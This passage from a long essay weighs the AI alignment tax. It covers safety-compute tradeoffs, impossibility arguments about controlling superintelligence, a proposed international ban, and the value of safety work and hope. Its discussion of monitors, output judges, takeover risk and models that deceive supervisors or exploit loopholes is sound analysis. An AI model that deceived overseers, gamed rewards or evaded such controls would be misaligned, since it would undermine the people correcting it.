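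But slower progress also hurts customers, who have to wait longer for better models and for the computing power that capability research will release when it is finished. How much the wait matters depends on how much of that power they can use. If they could use all of it, their share would jump to 95% at the end, so any delay would hurt them a lot and they would be better off giving up some power at the start. If their share stayed at 45%, because the lab had built its computers for training and couldn't easily use them to serve customers, delay would do them little harm and capability research should contribute too. Taking power from customers and taking it from capability research are equally good options when customers would end up with 63.5%.

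This threshold depends on the lab's starting position. According to Gan, one frontier lab's accounts for 2026 show at least 73% of its spending on computing power going to uses other than paying customers. A lab that already spends so much on research loses little time when it gives up a small part, so taking computing power from capability research would cause a smaller loss than taking it from customers, even if customers could use everything it released. A larger sacrifice also favors taking from research, because each further unit is worth more to customers as they are left with less. If the limit on their losses were three times as high, taking from research would cause the smaller loss whatever happened at the end.

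In the main case, where customers give up computing power for safety work, the risk of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%. If the risk at full speed is only 25%, it falls to 14%. The lab does more of the safety work early, because knowledge gained then protects people for longer and because customers' computing power becomes more valuable as models improve. If the lab could also cut capability research, the risk would fall by less than one additional percentage point.

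Lowering the risk to 51% uses none of the lead, and customers lose less than 0.4% of their services over five years. With the same fitted productivity, learn-then-replay uses 7.5 to 12 months of lead and lowers the risk to 2–8%. In Gan's models, then, a modest reallocation removes about a third of the risk, and using the lead can remove most of the rest.

### When safety research is less productive than expected

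The AI Futures Project's options fail in different ways if safety research is less productive than hoped. Minimum shares, a pause of fixed length and a lag on research models all set the pace of development in advance, so the lab stays on schedule but runs a higher risk than the government expected. Under a cap on risk, the lab has to wait until it has learned enough. In a version of Gan's model where the lab slows down whenever it reaches the cap, it uses exactly 12 months of lead at the fitted productivity. It needs 25 months at half that productivity and 52 months at a quarter.

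If safety research achieved nothing, slowing down could raise the probability of catastrophe by keeping dangerous models in operation for longer. The minimum shares would raise it by about 5 percentage points. The lag on research models would raise it by about 17 points, because the lag delays progress most when the models are most dangerous. An early pause would still lower the probability by about 5 points, because computing power grows during the pause and the lab later passes through the most dangerous stages faster. That benefit would disappear if moving faster made each advance more dangerous, as people who worry about a stock of unused chips expect.

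A cap on risk seems safer than a fixed schedule because a shortfall in safety then leads to a missed deadline, which a government can see, instead of extra risk, which it can't. But the assessors who enforce the cap have to estimate how much protection safety research has provided. If they overestimate it, they will let companies advance while the true risk is above the cap, and no missed deadline will reveal the error. Minimum shares have the advantage that auditors can check them without knowing how productive the research is.

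### The number nobody has measured

Nobody has measured safety productivity as these models define it, which is how much a month of research reduces the chance of catastrophe. Gan infers it from two judgements. The AI Futures Project wrote, "for the sake of example", that racing might carry a 75% risk and that a well-run cap on risk might reduce this to about 40%. Gan assumes that the cap would do as much good as a 12-month pause at the start, and calculates how productive safety research must be for the pause to reduce risk by that much.

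A different guess would have changed the answer. If the group had written 60% instead of 40%, the same method would put the productivity of safety research at only about 0.43 times the fitted value. That is below the minimum of 0.57, so a one-year lead would not be enough under any policy.

Many forecasters put the risk from AI well below 75%, which favours the opposite conclusion. Gan reports that a lower risk doesn't change his thresholds, but only because he lowers the ceiling in proportion. If the risk at full speed were 25% and the ceiling stayed the same, the final hazard would have to fall about 12-fold instead of 57-fold. The productivity of safety research would then need to be only about 0.35 times the fitted value to pass the test.

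Both papers are also recent preprints by a single author, dated November 2026, so other researchers have had little time to check them. Gan used an AI model to help derive the algebra and write the simulations, and says he checked all the results. The feasibility test is simple enough for a reader to verify by hand, but the estimates of remaining risk and lost services depend on many more assumptions, including that the lab obeys the rules and that the danger ends once AI surpasses the best human experts.

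Better evidence about safety productivity would be very valuable. In the model, ruling out values below the fitted one, instead of those below 0.69, cuts customers' losses from 13% of five-year services to about 4%. Amodei argues that today's models have made safety research far more productive than it was a few years ago. This is encouraging, but he gives no figure for the reduction in risk. Researchers can count the attacks that a new safeguard blocks, but they have no catastrophes to show them how much each blocked attack matters. They could more easily test whether safety methods developed on one model still work on the next, which would show how quickly the knowledge from a learning phase goes out of date. Without such evidence, a government that promises to limit both risk and delay should decide beforehand which promise it will break if it can't keep both.

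## What follows if no payment would be enough?

A longer lead helps only if safety research can eventually make the system safe. Some writers doubt that it can, and people often run together three claims about why:

- No system can be both safe and useful, whatever anyone pays.
- Such a system is possible, but developers can't build it in the time available.
- Developers could build it in time, but nobody will pay for it.

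The tax is infinite only if a safe system is impossible. Let T(t) be the smallest payment that would make the system safe by year t. If the tax is infinite, T(t) is infinite for every t, and neither money nor delay will help. If developers only lack time, T(t) is infinite this year but becomes finite later, so a long enough delay would help. If nobody will pay, T(t) is already finite but exceeds the safety budget, and the remedies are subsidies, laws and agreements that make payment easier.

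In April 2022 Yudkowsky announced, ostensibly as an April Fool's joke, that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the non-profit he co-founded, had adopted the strategy of "death with dignity". Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, quotes his explanation that humanity wasn't going to solve the alignment problem, "or even try very hard". He was predicting that humanity would fail and would make too little effort, which doesn't imply that no solution exists.

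### The case that control is impossible

In *On Controllability of AI*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2020) comes close to arguing that the tax is infinite. He takes the hardest case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, and asks whether people could benefit from it while staying safely in control.

He describes four kinds of control, using the example of a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop. Under explicit control, the car stops at once, even in the middle of a highway. Under implicit control, it waits for a safe place. Under aligned control, it guesses that the passenger needs a restroom and drives to the next rest stop. Under delegated control, it doesn't wait for orders and may stop at the gym because it believes the passenger would benefit from a workout.

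Explicit control fails when someone gives the order "Disobey!", because the AI violates the order whether it obeys or not. Delegated control leaves every decision to the AI. Implicit and aligned control trade some control for some safety and, in Yampolskiy's view, guarantee neither.

Yampolskiy also argues that nobody can predict a superintelligence's decisions, because anyone who could would be equally intelligent. Whatever controlled it would have to be at least as intelligent, and would then need a controller of its own. He adds that a general system can fail in an unlimited number of ways, so no finite list of fixes will cover them all. He concludes that people can make AI safer but never completely safe, and that when human survival is at stake "there is no such thing as partial safety".

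These arguments are much stronger against perfect control than against adequate control. A contradictory order would defeat any obedient agent, including a human one, and an AI that refused such orders could still be safe and useful. A weak chess player can't predict a strong program's moves but can predict that it will win. Similarly, people need to know whether a superintelligence will do something terrible, which is hard, but they don't need to foresee each decision. Yampolskiy also accepts that losing control to an AI doesn't have to lead to catastrophe. Under Christiano's definition, an AI that made most decisions could still be aligned if it was trying to do what people wanted.

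The disagreement is mostly about how safe AI must be. In terms of Cotton-Barratt's risk contours, the tax could be infinite for zero risk and quite modest for a risk of 1 in 10,000 a year. Yampolskiy could reply that small risks add up because a superintelligence might run forever, but 1 in 10,000 a year comes to about 1% a century, and the background hazard used earlier, from pandemics and nuclear war, was eight times as high. A superintelligence that removed most of that hazard would make people safer overall. Yampolskiy also writes that people can make AI safer "in proportion to our efforts", which would be false if the tax were infinite at every level of safety.

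### Proofs about verification

Other arguments for impossibility rely on a theorem that Henry Rice published in 1953. It implies that no program can correctly determine, for every possible program, whether that program's behaviour has some property, such as being safe.

*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) explains the idea with an imaginary verifier that reads any AI's code and reports whether the AI is aligned. A programmer could write an AI that runs the verifier on its own code, then misbehaves if the result is "aligned" and behaves well if the result is "misaligned". The verifier is wrong either way, so no such verifier can exist.

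This rules out a test that works for every AI, but developers can choose which AI to build. Melo and colleagues suggest building one from components already proved safe, combined so that the proof still holds for the whole. They also propose adding a judge, a program that checks each output and replaces any unacceptable one with a harmless default. The judge takes extra computing time and the defaults make the system less useful, but both of these alignment taxes are finite.

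The design works only if the AI always finishes its computation, so an agent that runs in a loop would need a limit on its number of steps. A greater difficulty, which Melo and colleagues acknowledge, is writing the judge. For a superintelligence, the judge would have to recognise every harmful plan, including those no person understands, and that is a large part of the original problem.

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, objects that a proof of an AI's safety may no longer hold after the AI rewrites itself. Rice's theorem, applied in a similar way, implies that no algorithm can determine for every such system whether its next change will keep it safe. A second AI could supervise the changes, but if it were general enough for the job, people would have the same trouble verifying it. Gumbau Mezquita concludes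 that only a narrow AI, one that has stopped changing in the relevant sense, can have a lasting guarantee of safety.

He allows that people may be able to verify one fixed system at one moment, though the check could take impractically long. He also accepts that developers can contain a system if they give up some generality, some speed or the exactness of the guarantee. A developer could therefore freeze each new version, check it, and discard any it couldn't verify. That would be slow and might leave few usable versions, but the theorem doesn't show it would leave none.

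*The Alignment Trap* (2025) argues geometrically that safe ways of behaving have "measure zero" among all possible ones, so someone who picked at random would have no chance of finding one. But developers don't choose an AI's behaviour at random. Whole numbers also have measure zero among all numbers, and they are easy to find without a random search. The paper also argues that verifying safety is coNP-complete, which means that nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. Checking circuits is similarly hard in the worst case, but chip designers do it routinely because the cases they meet are usually easier.

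*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025) proves that there are truths an AI system can never verify, and adds that people have similar limits. Passengers trust pilots without proof that every pilot is safe, but they have long experience of pilots, and nobody has experience of superintelligence. The theorems mean that developers can't use a universal test in place of that experience.

### The case that there is too little time

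In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky wrote that none of his argument "is about anything being impossible in principle", though he is often taken to believe that alignment is impossible. He imagines receiving a textbook from a hundred years in the future containing all the simple ideas that turned out to work. Yampolskiy quotes him as saying that he would feel "very relaxed" about people's chances if they had 200 years and no penalty for failure.

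*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, limits its claim in a similar way. According to its thesis, as quoted in *IABIED Book Review*, everyone will die if anyone builds a superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques", so the outcome could be different with better techniques.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by four MIRI researchers (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), gives a short version of the argument. Developers train modern AI instead of writing it line by line. Training adjusts up to trillions of internal numbers, and nobody can set a system's goals by editing them or say with certainty why it made a particular choice. Current models already lie to users and exploit loopholes in their tasks, despite their developers' best efforts. Harder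 problems may appear only in systems powerful enough to prevent people from correcting them, so developers might not get a second attempt if the first fails.

More money might not make AI safe quickly. In its *Briefing on Extinction-Level AI Threats*, MIRI doubts that even a well-funded crash programme could correctly identify an adequate solution. Funders might pay for a hundred proposals and have no reliable way to tell which one worked before everything depended on it. MIRI reports that its research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments intervene aggressively.

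Critics mostly dispute the evidence for such confidence. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, argue that the book doesn't supply the evidence needed to support its title. They published the essay on their own AI company's website, so they have a stake in the question, but that doesn't answer the objection. Collier, in *More Was Possible*, complains that the book never fully explains some of its premises.

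Today's failures show that developers can't reliably control what their models do. To conclude that extinction is nearly certain, one must also assume that the failures will get worse with capability, that developers won't notice in time, and that no later correction will be possible. Each assumption is plausible, but if each had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance of all three being true would be only about 50%. That would still be far above any limit on risk discussed so far.

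Slow progress to date is also weak evidence about how long a solution will take. Christiano, whom Yampolskiy quotes, says that people usually solve clean algorithmic problems within ten years or prove them impossible, and that early failures are little guide to how hard a problem is. Developers also hope that AI systems will do much of the research. Scher and colleagues reply that early systems may not be capable enough, and more capable ones may be too dangerous to use.

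### An endless task with a yearly cost

Some writers think alignment can't be permanently solved but don't consider it hopeless. *Why “Solving Alignment” Is Likely a Category Mistake* compares alignment to parenting, marriage and relations between countries. Nobody solves these once and for all, because the people involved keep changing and have to keep adjusting to each other. A commenter objected that an automated system good at making such adjustments would count as a solution.

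*alignment is infinite* explains why even such a system would never be finished. As people become more intelligent, they will keep encountering new ways of thinking, and they can seldom understand one properly before somebody starts using it. For example, a bright person in 1900 could hardly have worked out how to manage the internet. No textbook written in advance would be enough, so people would have to keep writing new ones.

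An endless task has an infinite total cost only in the sense that policing or road repair does. A society that spends 2% of its income on safety every year can afford to do so forever, even though the total grows without limit. The task becomes unaffordable if its cost keeps growing faster than income. A cost that began at 1% of income and grew by 10% a year, while income grew by 3%, would consume all of the society's income after about 70 years.

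Marriage and diplomacy are also comforting analogies because people usually survive when marriages and diplomacy fail. *Why “Solving Alignment” Is Likely a Category Mistake* notes that about 40% of marriages end in divorce. Continual correction works only while people can still make corrections, and they no longer could if a superintelligence seized control.

*alignment is infinite* avoids this difficulty by separating the endless task from smaller, finite ones. One is to create a system smarter than present-day humanity that is safe to create. Its example is humanity next year, which will know more than it does now. Another is to end the current period of danger by persuading people to ban artificial general intelligence. The essay considers both tasks quite solvable, but says that building a separate, non-human intelligence greater than ours any time soon is a terrible idea. It therefore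 doesn't support the hope that a modest yearly payment would keep such a system safe.

### Does an unpayable cost make the problem non-actionable?

If no payment would make superintelligence safe, treating the danger as a problem can seem pointless. One argument for this view relies on the principle that people have a duty to do something only if they are able to do it. This principle, known as "ought implies can", is usually associated with the philosopher Immanuel Kant.

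If nobody can make a superintelligence safe, the principle excuses developers from the duty to make it safe, but not for building it. If a mechanic can't repair a car's brakes, the mechanic has no duty to repair them, but the owner still has a duty not to drive the car. What people "can" do also depends on who they are. A single researcher can't stop the development of AI, but the American and Chinese governments together might be able to.

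Effective altruists, who try to do as much good as possible with limited resources, have a different version. They often estimate the value of spending another dollar on a problem by multiplying three quantities:

The good done by one extra dollar equals (good done by solving 1% of the problem) × (percentage of the problem solved when resources rise by 1%) × (percentage rise in resources from one dollar).

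The middle quantity is tractability. If extra work solves none of the problem, tractability is zero and so is the value of the dollar, however great the danger. In Jones's model, too, the best amount to spend is zero when money can't remove any of the risk. Yampolskiy makes a related complaint, that researchers are spending resources on control without first showing that it is possible.

This is a good reason to stop paying for a solution that can't exist. But tractability depends on how the problem is stated. "Make a superintelligence safe" could have zero tractability even if "prevent a superintelligence from killing people" did not, because people can also prevent those deaths by not building one. The argument also works only if tractability is exactly zero, and neither Yampolskiy's arguments nor the theorems establish that for any standard short of perfect safety.

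Christiano points out that proving alignment impossible would make it easier for everyone to agree not to build dangerous systems, since nobody wants an unaligned one. MIRI, which spent years on the technical problem, has already turned to warning the public and drafting an international agreement, according to *MIRI’s 2025 Fundraiser*.

In the model from the start, working AI is worth 100, so any tax above 100 rules out building safely, just as an infinite tax would. Rejecting that option therefore doesn't require proof that safe AI is impossible. The remaining options are not building, which is worth 0, and building unsafely, which is worth −120 at a 20% risk of losing 1,000.

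People could also build something weaker. Yampolskiy recommends investigating a collection of powerful but narrow systems, each easier to control than a general one. If they were worth 40 and carried a 1% risk of the same catastrophe, their expected value would be 0.99 × 40 − 0.01 × 1,000 = 29.6. That is less than a third of what a safe general system would be worth, but better than building nothing. Yampolskiy notes that such systems may together act like a general one, so the risk could be higher than it seems.

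Limiting the damage is also worth a finite amount. If better-defended computer networks and protection against pandemics halved the loss to 500, building unsafely would be worth −20 instead of −120. Not building would still be better, but if a reckless developer was certain to go ahead, the preparations would be worth up to 100. Scher and colleagues doubt that defence would be enough on its own, because some attacks, perhaps including biological ones, may be far cheaper to carry out than to stop.

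### What a ban would cost

No single developer can ensure that nobody builds a superintelligence, so preventing one requires a ban that covers everyone. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China stopped without binding other countries, the next competitor would probably take a couple of years to catch up.

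Their draft treaty would ban training any new model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. The upper limit is strict, since the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. People could keep using existing models, and the treaty would make exceptions for specialised systems such as self-driving cars.

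The main cost of a ban would be the lost benefits of more capable AI, and nobody knows how large those are. Suppose a 20-year ban lowered economic growth by one percentage point a year. Output over the period would average about 10% lower, a total loss of about two years' output, or $170,000 per American at today's level. At $10 million a life, the ban would be worthwhile if it lowered each person's risk of death by 1.7 percentage points. At the much lower value that Chevalier infers from asteroid defence, it would have to lower the risk by about 23 points.

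Scher and colleagues argue that even moderate estimates of extinction risk, such as 10%, justify a ban. Removing a 10% risk would be enough to justify a ban at the first value but not at the second. A ban would have to reduce the risk by more if it prevented AI from curing major diseases. People who expect superintelligence to give them centuries of extra life would forgo enormous benefits, which is why, in Bostrom's simplest model, never launching is the best choice only when the risk is extremely high.

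Scher and colleagues list further drawbacks. The United States would give up its lead, inspections could expose secrets, and AI companies and financial markets would lose money. Governments could also abuse their new powers to track chips and researchers. They answer that without a ban, perhaps one to ten people would control an aligned superintelligence, which would be a worse threat to freedom. This reply is fair if alignment is possible, but it fails if the tax is infinite, because nobody would then control the superintelligence.

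Enforcement would not have to be expensive. The treaty would require any group of more than 16 H100 chips (16 cost about $500,000 in 2025) to be in a monitored facility. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the research it would restrict. Assigning a full-time inspector to each of 50,000 researchers, at $200,000 per inspector, would cost $10 billion a year, a tenth of the annual safety spending that Jones calls straightforward to justify. Coercion is a more serious problem. If a state broke the rules, other countries would begin with diplomacy and sanctions, but could go on to disrupt its projects by other means, at some risk of war.

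Evading the treaty would become easier if research continued. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls by a factor of three each year. After five years at that rate, 16 chips could do what takes nearly 3,900 today. A single invention can also advance the field by several years. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, advanced it by about two. The treaty therefore restricts research as well as chips, a step Scher and colleagues dislike but consider unavoidable.

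The draft may already be too permissive. It controls the training of new models much more than the use of existing ones, and it warns that this would not be enough once AI could do a substantial part of AI research. Anthropic already uses its frontier models to help build their successors. A ban that began now might need to limit how people use existing models, which would require more intrusive inspections and give up more of AI's benefits.

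A ban can still be worthwhile if it sometimes fails. Let q be the probability that someone evades it and builds an unsafe superintelligence, and K its other costs. With the earlier figures, the ban is worth −120q − K, compared with −120 if everyone builds unsafely. It is therefore better when

K < 120(1 − q).

If the ban had a 50% chance of failing, it would be worth a cost of up to 60. But a secret project might be less careful. If its risk of catastrophe was 40% instead of 20%, evasion would be worth −340, and a ban with more than about a 35% chance of failing would be worse than no ban, even if it cost nothing. The value of a ban therefore depends heavily on whether inspectors could find a secret project early.

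The ban itself may be worth the sacrifices it requires, even if governments can't make them. Scher and colleagues accept that governments don't yet have the political will for their treaty, and propose starting with less demanding steps such as sharing information.

How long the ban must last depends on why developers can't make AI safe. If they only need more time, governments can lift the ban once researchers have a working solution. With a 1% chance of evasion each year, a 20-year ban would have an 18% chance of being evaded. If superintelligence can't be made safe, the ban has to last as long as anyone can build it, and at the same rate the chance of evasion would reach 63% after a century and keep rising.

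## Why hope or work on the problem when the cost may be out of reach?

People have to decide whether to work on AI safety before anyone knows whether the alignment tax is infinite, finite but too high, or already low enough to accept. Unless they are certain that nothing can reduce the danger, they have some reason to act. The strength of that reason depends on the chance that a little more effort will make the difference.

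### What a small contribution is worth

Suppose there is a 50% chance that the tax is infinite and a 30% chance that it is already within the safety budget. In the remaining 20% of cases it is between one and two times the budget, with every value in that range equally likely. Raising the budget by a tenth would cover a tenth of the range, so the chance of success would rise by

0.1 × 20% = 2 percentage points.

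Researchers could achieve the same by lowering the tax by one-eleventh, which would bring it down from 1.1 times the budget to the size of the budget.

Suppose one person contributes one ten-thousandth of the increase through donations, research or campaigning. That person adds 0.02/10,000, or two in a million, to the chance of success. In the opening example, an unsafe system had a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe and a safer one had a 2% chance. If a catastrophe would kill 8 billion people, and developers would build unsafely whenever they couldn't afford the tax, that person's contribution would save about 2,900 lives on average.

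The probability that the tax is slightly above the budget matters most. If there were a 98% chance that the tax was infinite and a 1% chance of each of the other two cases, the same person would add one in ten million. That is a twentieth as much, but it would still save more than 100 lives on average.

How much extra money helps also depends on how wide the range of possible costs is. Cotton-Barratt allowed for a tax of a thousand times the spending on capability. If the last 20% of probability were spread from one to 1,000 times the budget, with each doubling equally likely, a tenth more money would add only about 0.3 percentage points to the chance of covering the cost.

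### Thresholds, duplicated work and harm

The calculation divides the 2 points equally among contributors, although the tax is a single number that the budget either reaches or doesn't. Most contributions will therefore change nothing, just as most votes don't change an election. Someone who doesn't know where the threshold is still has a two-in-a-million chance of supplying the amount that crosses it, so the average effect of a contribution is the same. But if they learn that the tax is certainly at least 1.5 times the budget, and that the budget can't grow by more than a tenth, further contributions to the budget can't close the gap.

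The benefit is also smaller when someone else would have done the work. If a person takes a research job that someone 90% as good would otherwise have taken, they add only two in ten million, unless the other candidate goes on to do something equally useful. Likewise, a donor may pay for a project that another donor would have funded.

Some efforts to make AI safe do harm. People may publish methods that speed up capability research, or make an unsafe system look safe enough to launch. Suppose an effort has a 60% chance of adding two in a million to the chance of success and a 40% chance of subtracting the same amount. The average benefit falls to 0.4 in a million. If the possible harm is twice the possible benefit, at the same odds, the effort lowers the chance of success on average, and the person would do better not to make it.

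### Finding out how hard alignment is

Researchers can also try to learn which case holds. In the opening example, a system made safer at a cost of 30 was worth 48, and an unsafe one was worth −120. Suppose society spends its whole safety budget of 30 without knowing whether that is enough. It has a 30% chance of getting 48 and a 70% chance of getting −150, which is the loss of 120 from the unsafe system plus the 30 wasted on safety. The average is about −91, so society should not build the system.

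If researchers first found out whether 30 was enough, society could build only in the 30% of cases where it was. The average would be 0.3 × 48 = 14.4, compared with 0 for not building, so the research would be worth up to 14.4 even though it made no system safer.

An imperfect test is worth less. If it passes 80% of the affordable cases but also 5% of the others, the average is about 6. If it passes more than about 11% of the others, society would do better to ignore the test and not build.

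To design such tests, people who disagree about how hard alignment is could state what each view predicts about today's systems. In *Success without dignity*, Karnofsky (2023), who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, lists several things that affect the difficulty. One is how accurately people can reward an AI in training, since an AI that scores better by deceiving its supervisors may learn to deceive them. Another is whether supervisors approve each step of a task or only its final result. The difficulty also depends on whether an AI more naturally learns to do what its supervisor wants or to do whatever earns a reward, and on whether capable systems tend to form ambitious goals.

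When Karnofsky wrote this, the most capable models had received little training on the results of long tasks, which he found reassuring. He guessed correctly that this would change. Companies now rely heavily on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its results. OpenAI paused this kind of training after its agents attacked Hugging Face.

Good results are harder to interpret than bad ones. A model too weak to deceive its overseers will pass a test for deception, but that is little evidence about a stronger model. Researchers could make a similar mistake if they solved the easy problems first and used their speed on those to judge how difficult the rest would be, because the hard problems may be of a different kind.

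### What hope involves

Someone may accept all this arithmetic and still find it hard to keep working for a two-in-a-million chance. Hope might help, but philosophers disagree about what it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a standard account in which hoping for something means wanting it and believing it is possible but not certain. Most versions set no minimum probability, so by this definition almost anyone who wants safe AI and hasn't ruled it out already hopes for it.

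The standard account of hope does not easily distinguish it from despair. Two researchers may want safe AI equally and both put its chance at 5%, yet one hopes and the other despairs. The account also doesn't explain why hope keeps people going when the odds are poor.

Pettit (2004) answers by comparing hope with precaution in *Hope and Its Place in Mind*. A householder who has accepted a builder's price of $100,000 is wise to plan as if the work will cost $110,000, even without believing that it will. This precaution protects the householder from an unexpected bill. In what Pettit calls substantial hope, people act as if something they want has a good chance of happening, whatever they believe about the odds. Doing so protects them from losing heart and keeps their plans steady when the evidence gets better or worse from day to day.

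Pettit observes that many people find a 10% chance of success so depressing that they try less hard, which lowers the chance further. Someone who stays hopeful can keep trying and so preserve the full 10% chance. Pettit denies that this hope is self-deception, because hopeful people can admit the true odds while choosing not to dwell on them.

This attitude helps a researcher, but it is dangerous in anyone who decides whether to launch a system. A developer who acted as if the safety work had probably succeeded might accept a 20% risk of catastrophe without noticing, so whoever decides on the launch should use Pettit's precaution instead.

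According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Adrienne Martin argues that hopeful people usually consider their actual chances good enough to try, rather than acting as if those chances were better. In her view, a hopeful person also treats the attraction of the outcome as a reason to plan for it, imagine it and work towards it. A review of her book *How We Hope* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews explains that people should estimate the odds from the evidence, but decide on practical grounds whether to treat their desire as a reason. On this account, a researcher can hope for safe AI and still give a developer an honest estimate of the risk.

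### Whether hope is a reason to work

Hope can be irrational if a person has no good grounds for thinking the outcome possible, or if hoping doesn't serve their aims. Philosophers disagree about whether low odds alone can make hope irrational. In *Hope and Reasons*, Moellendorf argues that people may hope only if they have adequate reasons. On that view, the lack of proof that safe superintelligence is impossible might not be enough reason to hope for it.

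Hope can help by making a researcher more likely to finish a project. Suppose a ten-year project would add two in a million to the chance of success, but only if finished. If a discouraged researcher has a 50% chance of finishing it and a hopeful one has an 80% chance, hope raises the expected contribution from 1 in a million to 1.6 in a million. This is an ordinary expected-value argument for staying hopeful, and it gives no reason to start a project that would achieve nothing even if finished.

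Other philosophers think hope can do more. Rioux argues that people can seriously commit to pursuing a difficult goal without believing they will reach it, because hope can justify the actions the commitment requires. Jackson (2020) argues that hope, like belief and faith, can make it rational to keep a long-term commitment despite contrary evidence. A researcher who accepted this would have a reason not to reconsider their career every time a company released a more capable model. They would still need some other reason to choose AI safety, and they should be willing to stop if research showed their approach couldn't work.

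A duty could give someone a reason to work on the problem even when success is unlikely. *Inefficacy, Despair, and Difference-Making*, by the philosopher Andrew Chignell, discusses people who think it wrong to buy certain products but buy them anyway because their own choices seem to make no difference. It opens with a passage in which Kant says that doubts about success don't cancel a duty to try unless failure becomes certain. This gives a reason only to someone who already has the duty. An engineer who helps build dangerous systems may have one, but it is less clear that a bystander does.

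Writers on climate change have had a similar argument about despair. McKinnon (2014), in *Climate change*, argues that people who despair because they think their own emissions make no difference rely on unsound judgements. *In Defence of Despair about Climate Breakdown*, which takes the opposite side, summarises her reasoning as being that despair suits situations people can't affect, and they can affect the climate. We can be less confident that more work would bring the alignment tax within reach.

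Pettit thinks groups need hope too. Each member's work makes sense only if the others do theirs, which nobody can be sure of, so the members agree to act as if everyone will contribute. If enough of them stop doing so, the group falls apart. In the example, 10,000 people together produce the 2 percentage points. If one of them gave up publicly and ten others followed, the loss would be 22 in a million instead of two.

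### Working against poor odds

Yudkowsky's "death with dignity" strategy of 2022 was for people who believed the odds were far worse than in the example. He thought survival was so unlikely that doubling the chance would still leave it at about 0%, and that people would struggle to stay motivated by a goal they almost certainly couldn't reach. He suggested aiming for dignity instead, which he measured by the logarithm of humanity's odds of survival.

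The odds of survival are the chance of survival divided by the chance of extinction, and each doubling of the odds adds one unit of dignity. A project that raises the chance of survival from 0.1% to 0.2% adds about as much dignity as one that raises it from 10% to 18%. This measure may keep people working when the odds are terrible, but it is a poor guide to choosing between the two projects, because the second saves about 80 times as many lives on average.

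Yudkowsky also warned against assuming that an unlikely plan will work on the grounds that everyone will die if it doesn't. People who reason this way, he said, seldom stop at one convenient assumption. After four, each with a 30% chance of being true, they are planning for a situation with less than a 1% chance of being real. He expected such plans to do harm as well as fail, and thought that only people who kept an accurate view of their situation could take advantage of unexpected good luck.

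Raising the safety budget helps only if the tax is slightly too high, but it doesn't break this rule, because the calculation gives that case its actual probability. Someone who assumed that the tax was finite could overlook better options. Suppose the same effort, spent on a ban, would add five in a million to the chance of avoiding catastrophe if the tax were infinite, and nothing otherwise. With a 50% chance that the tax is infinite, working on the ban adds an expected 2.5 in a million, which is more than raising the budget adds.

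*Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* accepts for the sake of argument that humanity is probably doomed and that people should maximise the log odds of survival. It objects only to the talk of dying, which it describes as depressing and likely to make people less effective. In card games, a losing player's "outs" are the cards that could still win the game. The player is right to plan for those cards, because with any other card they lose whatever they do. People working on AI know much less than the player does about which cases are already lost.

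MIRI kept working after Yudkowsky's announcement. It was already shifting from research towards policy when MIRI (2024) described its strategy. That shift makes sense for an organisation that expects the tax to stay too high for as long as companies keep racing.

Karnofsky disputes the odds, giving humanity more than a 10% chance of avoiding an AI takeover even if the AI safety field stops growing and makes no surprising discoveries. He thinks developers might succeed with fairly simple measures, such as training AI "watchdogs" to find dangerous flaws in other AI systems. If such measures made systems of roughly human ability safe, developers could run many copies of those systems to do safety research and help contain more dangerous ones.

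He considers three objections. AI might become much more capable than its supervisors too quickly, systems with human-level ability might already have harmful goals, or a few misaligned systems might do more damage than many aligned ones could prevent. He thinks each is less than 50% likely to be right. But if each independently had a 40% chance of being right, and any one meant failure, the chance of success would be only about 22%. That fits his estimate of more than 10%, and he says he doesn't want anyone to relax.

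Karnofsky thinks that extra effort is most valuable when the outcome could go either way, and that many kinds of effort help, even imperfect ones, just as a bed net with holes can still prevent malaria. People who think only a miracle can prevent doom tend to value only delay and brilliant new ideas. Karnofsky also sees a use for better computer security, clear communication and a good reputation with regulators.

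In *Ten people on the inside*, Shlegeris (2025) asks what a few employees could do at a company that doesn't take misalignment seriously. Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, imagines ten such employees with about 3% of the company's computing power. They have to avoid making their colleagues' work harder, or the company will undo their changes. They could still collect evidence of danger, add safeguards that need few resources to the company's own use of AI, and do some alignment research. Researchers outside the company could help by developing methods that are ready to use.

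People in such a position could matter far more than the average contributor. Suppose three companies each run a 10% yearly risk of an AI takeover, and the ten employees reduce it to 9% at one of them. The total risk falls from 27.1% to 26.3%. Each of the ten has then reduced the risk by about 8 in 10,000, which is 400 times as much as the person who added two in a million. Shlegeris usually advises safety staff not to leave a company that has very few of them. He thinks one more person matters much less at Anthropic, where many others would try to introduce reasonable safeguards.

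Commenters doubted that ten people would have so much influence. One, who drew on experience at Google, said that almost every useful safeguard affects other people's work. This commenter guessed that the ten would get 0.3% of the computing power, but thought they could still do some useful work with it. Another warned that the company might keep information from the ten, or decide that people worried about misalignment were troublesome and stop hiring them.

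In the Redwood Research post on safety and usefulness, Shlegeris says he is now "less into this theory of change" and more interested in pushing companies to make bigger sacrifices. He also worries that taking a company's perspective made him think too much about what people with little influence can do. The change makes sense if the tax is well above what companies now accept. Ten employees can close a small gap with safeguards that take few resources, but closing a large one requires the company to raise its budget.

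### Small chances, other causes and the limits of duty

People can justify almost anything by reasoning from small chances of enormous benefits. If a project's success would allow 10,000 trillion future people to live, even a one-in-a-trillion chance of success would be worth 10,000 lives on average, and anyone can invent a story in which a project has a chance that small.

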